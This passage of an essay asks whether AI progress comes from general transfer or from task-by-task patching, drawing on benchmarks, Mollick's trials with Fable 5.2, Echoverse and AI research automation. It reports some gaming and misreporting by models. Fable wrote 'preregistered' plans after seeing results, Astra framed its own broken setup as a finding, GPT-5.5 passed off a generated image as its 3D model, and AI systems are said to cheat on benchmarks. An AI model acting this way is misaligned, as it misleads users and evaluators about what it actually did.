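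That interpretation changes if the filter missed much of the hacking material. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the material's effect is proportional to its amount. If the filter caught half of it, all the material together would account for 19 points, and most of the gain would still come from other training. If the filter caught only a sixth, the material would account for 57 points, nearly the whole gain. In practice, models often learn the most from the first examples of a skill, so even a filter that caught 90% of the material might leave most of its benefit.

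Some relevant material probably survived the filtering. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtering covered reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and later training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3. It would therefore have kept whatever that base learned about security in pretraining. Ordinary code also contains bug reports and fixes for security flaws, which are hard to remove without removing much of the programming data.

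K3 may also be a misleading baseline. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links K3's weakness at hacking to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot had trained it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If those outputs contained few attacks, K3 could have copied many of Fable's skills without this one. Its 33% would then be unusually low for a model of its general ability, and the later rise to 81% would exaggerate the effect of general training. This would also mean K3's other skills were not enough to make it a good hacker.

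The firmest result comes from comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro, because they differ mainly in the filtering. This particular filter lowered the score by 9.5 points. To measure transfer properly, Moonshot would have to estimate how much hacking material remained, or train several versions with progressively stricter filters. If the score levelled off near 81% as the remaining material approached zero, transfer would be the best explanation for that score.

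### Pokémon and the sources of progress in 2025

Claude's improvement at Pokémon, the earlier example of apparent transfer, is less formal evidence. In an online discussion of how far reinforcement learning generalises, an AI researcher doubted that the improvement showed transfer, because developers probably train for any benchmark that people talk about and someone had already built an elaborate harness for this one. The researcher promised to take an explicit denial seriously, and accepted one when someone quoted the page for Claude's Pokémon live stream, according to which Claude "has never been trained to play any Pokemon games".

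The denial rules out practice at Pokémon but not at similar games, and it doesn't cover the harness. When Anthropic presented the project in February 2025, the harness gave Claude screenshots, a memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Such help can greatly affect results, as OpenAI's two settings did on ARC-AGI-3.

The discussion included no figure for how much the Pokémon harness had contributed, and without one, Claude's better play is weak evidence of transfer. Testers could run an old and a new Claude in the same harness to measure how much the model had improved, then run the new one with only the screen and the buttons to measure how much it still relied on the harness.

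The same researcher had tried to divide up AI's apparent progress in 2025 in an editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research. It named five sources and gave each about 20%, with low confidence:

- real improvement in general ability
- test questions that had leaked into the training data
- tuning for a small set of fixed benchmarks
- reinforcement learning on a small set of useful tasks
- cheating by people

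According to the editorial, cheating by the AI systems themselves also contributed a small but growing amount. On this estimate, if a benchmark score rose by 20 points, 4 would reflect general ability. Another 4 would come from practice at useful tasks, which helps users but is consistent with patchwork AGI. The remaining 12 would not help anyone who wanted to use the model for a new task.

The equal shares are a guess, and the sources are hard to separate. In Surge AI's first experiment, training on a few hundred useful tasks seems to have improved programming too, so its effect would count partly as general ability. Later progress also makes it less likely that leaked questions or cheating explain the most impressive results. For example, no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed to be leaked before AI proved it in November 2026. But laboratories have trained their models hardest in mathematics,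 so such proofs don't show how much progress is general and how much comes from narrow training.

In the later discussion, the researcher quantified the main disagreement, expecting less than 10% transfer from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't, where 100% is full transfer. Another participant guessed that a model would usually need 3 to 10 times as much practice on checkable tasks to gain as much as it would from direct practice on a nearby uncheckable one. The guesses are compatible at the high end of that range, because needing ten times as much practice makes each hour about 10% as effective. Even that could be worthwhile where checkable practice costs little. The experiments on Qwen and Kimi do not test either guess, because all their main benchmarks have answers or results that a program can grade.

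### Whether transfer reaches further in larger models

The escape velocity argument requires transfer to strengthen as models grow and practise more kinds of task. The evidence on model size is mixed. In the WebShop experiment, the larger model gained more than twice as much from unrelated practice, and in *CrossEnv* only the smallest model got worse at long jobs late in training. But *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that maths training helped little outside maths, and that the largest models in the study, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a logic puzzle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many, so a trend between 3 and 14 billion is weak evidence about models of its size.

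*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes two projects, AgentWorldModel and Agent-World, in which adding environments raised scores steeply before the gains flattened. This seems to be evidence against escape velocity, but the flattening could have other causes. Scores flatten anyway as they approach the maximum a model of a given size can reach. Environments generated by the same program may also resemble one another, so the thousandth might add little variety even if a different kind of environment would add a lot.

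A better experiment would vary model size and the number of environments separately. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) already has part of this design. It sets aside 30 of 200 environments for testing and gives every training run 7,680 examples, so that runs with more environments do not also get more training. Researchers could repeat this with 10, 50 and 170 training environments and models of several sizes. If each added environment improved large models more than small ones on the 30 test environments, training would be transferring more broadly as models grew. If large models improved only on environments similar to those they trained on, continued patching would be more likely.

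Only the leading laboratories can test whether training on some tasks improves others in the largest models, and they rarely disclose what they trained on. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives OpenAI's Deep Research as an example. OpenAI said that it trained the web research tool by reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks, but not how many tasks it needed. If it needed a huge number, OpenAI had found a way to train on another kind of work. If it needed only a few, earlier training on maths and code had probably made browsing easier to learn. Users could not tell which had happened from the finished product.

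Toner guessed that general training would let models learn a much wider range of work from small, hand-made sets of hundreds or thousands of examples. She did not know how many kinds of task each set could cover. One set might be enough for a personal assistant, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights, scheduling meetings and preparing a daily briefing.

The problem gets worse as training becomes more varied. Maier reports that Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task at once, so outsiders can no longer assume that an unusual digital task is unlike those in its training. A new skill might have surprised the developer, or the developer might have used 50 environments to teach it. A laboratory could resolve this without publishing its data by leaving one whole field, such as tax accounting, out of a training run and publishing that model's score in the field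 beside the score of a version trained on everything. Moonshot did this with hacking, for a different reason.

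## Whether the human effort per new activity is falling

AI labs rarely disclose how much work went into a model's skills, but outsiders can see how much work remains when they give the model a new job. Nobody has yet run the full effort test, but several measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of it. Most suggest that people now do less work for each new activity, though none includes all the hours they spend.

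### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the widest measurement and covers 240 paid freelance projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

An AI agent gets the brief and the input files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. They assess the work as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could satisfy every item on a rubric and still look unprofessional. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

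In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

Nobody prepares the agent for a particular project, so the score is roughly the share of projects that need almost no added human effort. That share rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The index also meets two other conditions of the effort test, because outsiders chose the activities and the agent has to match a person's standard.

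Engineers do prepare the general set-up, though. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, which covered every field in the index. An agent had up to 24 hours per project and could use a powerful graphics chip. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. If engineers spent 500 hours preparing this set-up, that would be about two hours per project, and the average would fall if others later ran more projects in it.

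The original set-up gave models much less help. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a spending limit of $30 per project. Part of the rise in scores since 2025 therefore comes from better tools and bigger budgets. But the model itself also matters a great deal, since in July GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with much the same kind of help as Fable 5.

A rising score on a fixed list of projects is still only partial evidence of general ability. The projects have not changed since 2025, and although 230 of them are private, the 23 categories of work they come from are public, so a developer could build training environments aimed at those categories. If Anthropic did not do this for Fable 5.2, the rise is strong evidence of general ability.

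The score also doesn't measure how much help the other 141 projects would need. One might fail because a video lacks its last ten seconds, and another because the agent can't draw. In 2025, 35.7% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted or unusable files, faults that a person might fix quickly. But 45.6% were of poor quality. Evaluators could learn more by letting a person coach the agent after each failure and recording the minutes until the work was acceptable.

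Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and they required every brief to contain all the necessary information. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude jobs like that of Toner's university grants manager, who has to find out whom to ask. A high score would show that agents can do well-specified work, but somebody else would still have to specify it.

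Mazeika and colleagues argue that the index may nevertheless provide evidence about whether AI could do work that does not exist yet. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people moved to. An AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to do new jobs too. The argument depends on the condition about overfitting, because a model that had practised every current kind of work separately would get the same score without necessarily having those skills.

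Testers could check this condition with new projects from the categories that were left out. Mazeika and colleagues considered 43 categories of work suitable but ended up with projects from only 23. If Fable 5.2 did about as well on projects from the other 20 as it did on the original ones, preparation for the known categories could not explain much of its score.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published another new test, *GDPx*, in the same month that Fable 5.2 came out. It covered 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science, and the best model scored 12%. They set out to build a test at the limit of what models can do, so the low score should not be read as a gap reopening. They also chose the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, and left out government, where the county records office would belong.

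Another result from the freelance projects fits the patchwork picture better. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. The kind of work mattered more than the amount. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which skilled people do quickly. Laboratories have trained their models hardest on coding, but music and live games may be difficult simply because the agent's tools give it no good way to listen or react in time.

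### New jobs from a single prompt

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, had early access to Fable 5.2 and gave it jobs he made up after Anthropic had trained it. These trials, described in his newsletter One Useful Thing, come closer than the freelance index to testing a model on activities it wasn't prepared for.

In one, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keypad with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. He could find no public instructions for programming it. Given one prompt and no further help, Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keypad, worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob, and wrote six playable games. A programmer new to the keypad would surely have needed longer than Mollick took to write the prompt, so the ratio r of added effort to a newcomer's training would be far below 1.

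Like the records office's program, the keypad has no guide, so Fable's success with it counts in favour of the general view. But Fable succeeded by reading code, which is what models practise most. It might have struggled with a device whose behaviour it could discover only by pressing buttons and watching.

Mollick had also made games with an earlier Fable in June, as One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* describes. Those took an opening prompt and a couple more, some as vague as "make it better". The drop from about three prompts to one is consistent with falling human effort, though the games were different and three prompts were already very little work.

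Mollick next asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. To produce the first issues, Fable read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. When it asked to send requests for public records, Mollick told it to stop at a demonstration because he worried that the business would take people's money and give them too little in return.

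So the trial shows that Fable can plan a business, but not that it can run one. Mollick suspected he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be 156 hours a year, compared with the four he had offered. Much of the 156 hours would be ordinary supervision rather than preparation, and a human manager would need supervision too.

The remaining gaps were mostly in taste and judgement. Mollick asked Fable to make an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When Fable explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident readings without considering what Auden had written. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick was unsure how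 much of this was Fable's weakness and how much was his own failure to say what he wanted.

Fable also had trouble leaving things out. Mollick asked it for an original research paper, and it produced a clever study of how the fee for registering a company affects the number of registrations. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to preregister its methods, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results, but Fable kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

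Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper and thinks a person would have needed months. But no human has fully checked it. If an expert took 40 hours to check it, the total human effort would be about 40 hours, not less than one.

Mollick picked the jobs for these trials, mostly judged the results himself and did not give a newcomer the same tasks. Even a careful tester is likely to write about the jobs that make a good story. The trials are good evidence that Fable can handle some unprepared activities with little help, but they can't show what share of them it can handle.

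Epoch AI avoids some of this selection by using its own everyday work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would still have needed revision or gone back to its author. In one experiment, Astra set the text-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

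A score of 65% can leave more than 35% of the work to do, because someone has to find an error like Astra's before fixing it and may have to run the whole experiment again. In the November round, none of six newer models met the employee standard, so people still had to find and fix such errors.

Epoch has partly automated one task, making basic charts, and removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks. Removing them keeps the test useful to Epoch but makes it a poor record of falling effort, like a test drawn only from the GitHub reports that AI can't resolve.

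### Driverless taxis and robots

Human effort should be easier to count for driverless taxis, because each new city is a separate addition. But the available comparison covers learning to drive in the first place, not adding a city. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis had logged millions of hours, at least 10,000 times as many, and were still working up to motorways and snow.

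Those are hours of driving, though, not hours of human work per city. A person who can already drive needs only a few hours to learn their way around a new city. Suppose a taxi driver needs five hours, while a company spends 5,000 staff hours on maps and test drives before it opens there. Then r is 1,000. But every car in the fleet can use the same maps, so with 1,000 cars the company has spent five hours per car, the same as the driver.

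A high r may therefore be no obstacle for work that is much the same in thousands of places, but it is a serious obstacle where each workplace is different, as with the computer systems at Toner's university.

Showing whether patching takes less human effort over time would require a robotaxi company to publish the staff hours it spent on its second, fifth and twentieth cities, including hours spent helping stuck cars remotely. The number of cities is not enough, because a company can open them faster by hiring more people.

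General models have recently begun to control robots. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes substantially better control of physical robots, even on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained the model to do. Its video shows robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat the other general models run in the same harness, as well as most systems built specifically to control robots.

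If developers had to visit a thousand homes for every chore, as Patel suggested, a model trained mainly on text and code should not beat specialists at handling objects. This result favours the general view, but the evidence is limited because "explicitly" does not rule out training on similar tasks, and Anthropic chose what to show in the video.

Low human effort also means little if the robot fails, as it did with the laundry after five practice runs using the best model. Engineers could add human help in steps, such as one demonstration, then ten, then a new gripping tool, and record how much help the robot needs to do the laundry reliably. Repeating this for making beds would show whether the second chore needs less help.

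### When AI builds the practice worlds

AI can also reduce human effort by doing the patching. An engineer at Mechanize may spend a week on one task, but in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project from July 2026 by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, AI agents do most of this kind of work. The system builds imitation applications, such as an email service, a bank and a lodging site, in which other agents can practise using a computer.

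People first write a few examples of what users should be able to do. Agents expand these into a specification and a list of claims that a program can check, such as "a guest can book a room for four". *Builder* agents write the application and fill its database. *Verifier* agents then test each claim by operating the application as a user would. *Triage* agents group failures that seem to share a cause, and *fixer* agents repair them. An application moves to the next stage once at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains.

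Agents then write practice tasks about things that exist in the database. A verifier checks that each task is possible by working through the interface and reading the application's code. The system uses the database to grade attempts. If the task is to book a room, it compares the data before and after the attempt and looks for the booking. A language model makes the final comparison, but it is given only the outcome and the correct answer, so an agent can't pass by claiming success.

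The system treats each failed attempt as a possible fault in the application. On the lodging site, a faulty guest-count control prevented many correct bookings. People set such a control without thinking, so ordinary human testing could easily miss the fault. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. After a full round of repairs, a model trained on the site's tasks scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%, although the tasks had also changed.

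Pandya and colleagues used 12 of these practice worlds to train a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. It learned from 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4, a much larger model.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests in the practice worlds | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| Search filters of kinds it had not practised | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| Date pickers of kinds it had not practised | 34.0% | 52.0% |
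| WebVoyager (real websites) | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web (real websites) | 40.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved on unfamiliar controls, which are included in the first average. Copies that practised only date pickers or only search filters also got better at the other, so training on one kind of control can improve performance on another. The model improved slightly on real websites too, but this gain was a small fraction of the gain in the practice worlds, much as the patchwork picture predicts. Pandya and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the tasks, which mostly involve finding information on the real websites, while the practice worlds teach tasks such as making bookings and payments.

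When the number of practice attempts in the same worlds rose from 6,400 to about 20,000, results on real websites stayed flat or fell slightly, while adding new worlds kept improving them. If each world contains only a limited amount of transferable skill, developers will have to keep adding worlds. Carelessly built worlds may even make a model perform worse. In a small comparison, a model that practised in a shallow imitation fell from 80% to 75% on a real recipe site, while one that practised in a detailed imitation rose to 85%.

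The human effort per world is therefore the figure that matters, but Pandya and colleagues count tasks and attempts, not staff hours. People still write the first examples, decide which work is worth imitating, and supervise and check the whole process. This probably takes far less labour than building a copy of Slack by hand. If people spent 20 hours on each world, preparing an agent for a new office program could soon cost less than training a clerk.

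Most of the improvement, however, came from copying GPT-5.4, which makes a small model better at things a large one can already do but does not close a gap that all models share. Reinforcement learning is not limited to what a larger model can do, and in five of the worlds it raised the trained model's score on tasks not used in training from 58.8% to 68.0%. But Pandya and colleagues kept only tasks that the model already solved at least once in four tries. Where the model never succeeds, a person or an agent would still need to find an easier starting point.

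### AI's share of AI research

Building practice worlds is one part of AI research, and laboratories have begun to estimate how much of the rest their models can do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

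How much human effort this saves depends on checking. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and it takes v hours to find out whether it did. If the person has to redo every failure from the start, the average human time is

v + (1 − p) × T

so handing over the task saves time only if v is less than p × T. For a three-hour task, the limit was about 41 minutes at March's success rate and 83 minutes at October's. It would be 45 minutes at a success rate of 25% and 2 hours 22 minutes at 79%. If checking takes half an hour, the average human time on a three-hour task is now about 2.1 hours. The agent does nearly half the tasks, but the researcher saves only 29% of the time.

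OpenAI's figures meet the condition of repeated rounds, and the tasks are real. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As they learn what agents are good at, the success rate could rise even if the agents don't improve, or it could stay flat because researchers keep trying harder tasks. The spread from 25% to 79% is also surprising inside a company that could patch its own agents at any time. Perhaps the code that serves models depends on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, which would be another case of the local knowledge Toner describes.

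In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work Claude led, so the estimate doesn't show that human hours fell by 26%.

The effect on overall speed may be a better guide. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's pace of AI progress, though with much uncertainty. If the number of staff stayed the same, each step of progress would take about half as much human work. But this estimate concerns AI research, and the fall could equally come from patching faster or from needing fewer patches. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,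 a METR update from November, warn that models' AI research abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

If agents carry out more of the work, people might be left with choosing what to do and judging the results. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tests whether the choosing will remain with people. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Opus was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

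This is strong evidence that people will not keep the job of choosing experiments just because it takes taste. It is more limited evidence about choosing tasks, because people had already picked the eight problems and decided what would count as progress on each. Deciding that a county's records or a poet's lost course deserves attention is a different kind of choice, and Mollick's trials suggest that models still need help to recognise what the person wanted. The evidence also measures computing use rather than human hours.

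Judging may be harder to hand over to AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched the human ones overall. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it was far too lenient on the newest ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with the 6.25% people accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a real view of its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the sort of work agents still do badly.

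Training a model against such a judge would teach it to produce better fakes. Echoverse avoids this because it can check whether a booking is in the database. No database records whether a ring looks professional, so each new activity of that kind still needs people who can recognise a good result.

Evaluating a project can take people much less time than doing it. In the original freelance test, three evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes each per project. Their total of about 34 minutes was about 2% of the 28.9 hours that the professionals had needed on average to do the work. But the evaluators had a finished professional version to compare with, which a client commissioning something new would not have. Mazeika and colleagues also expect evaluators to need more time and experience as the agents' work becomes more complex.
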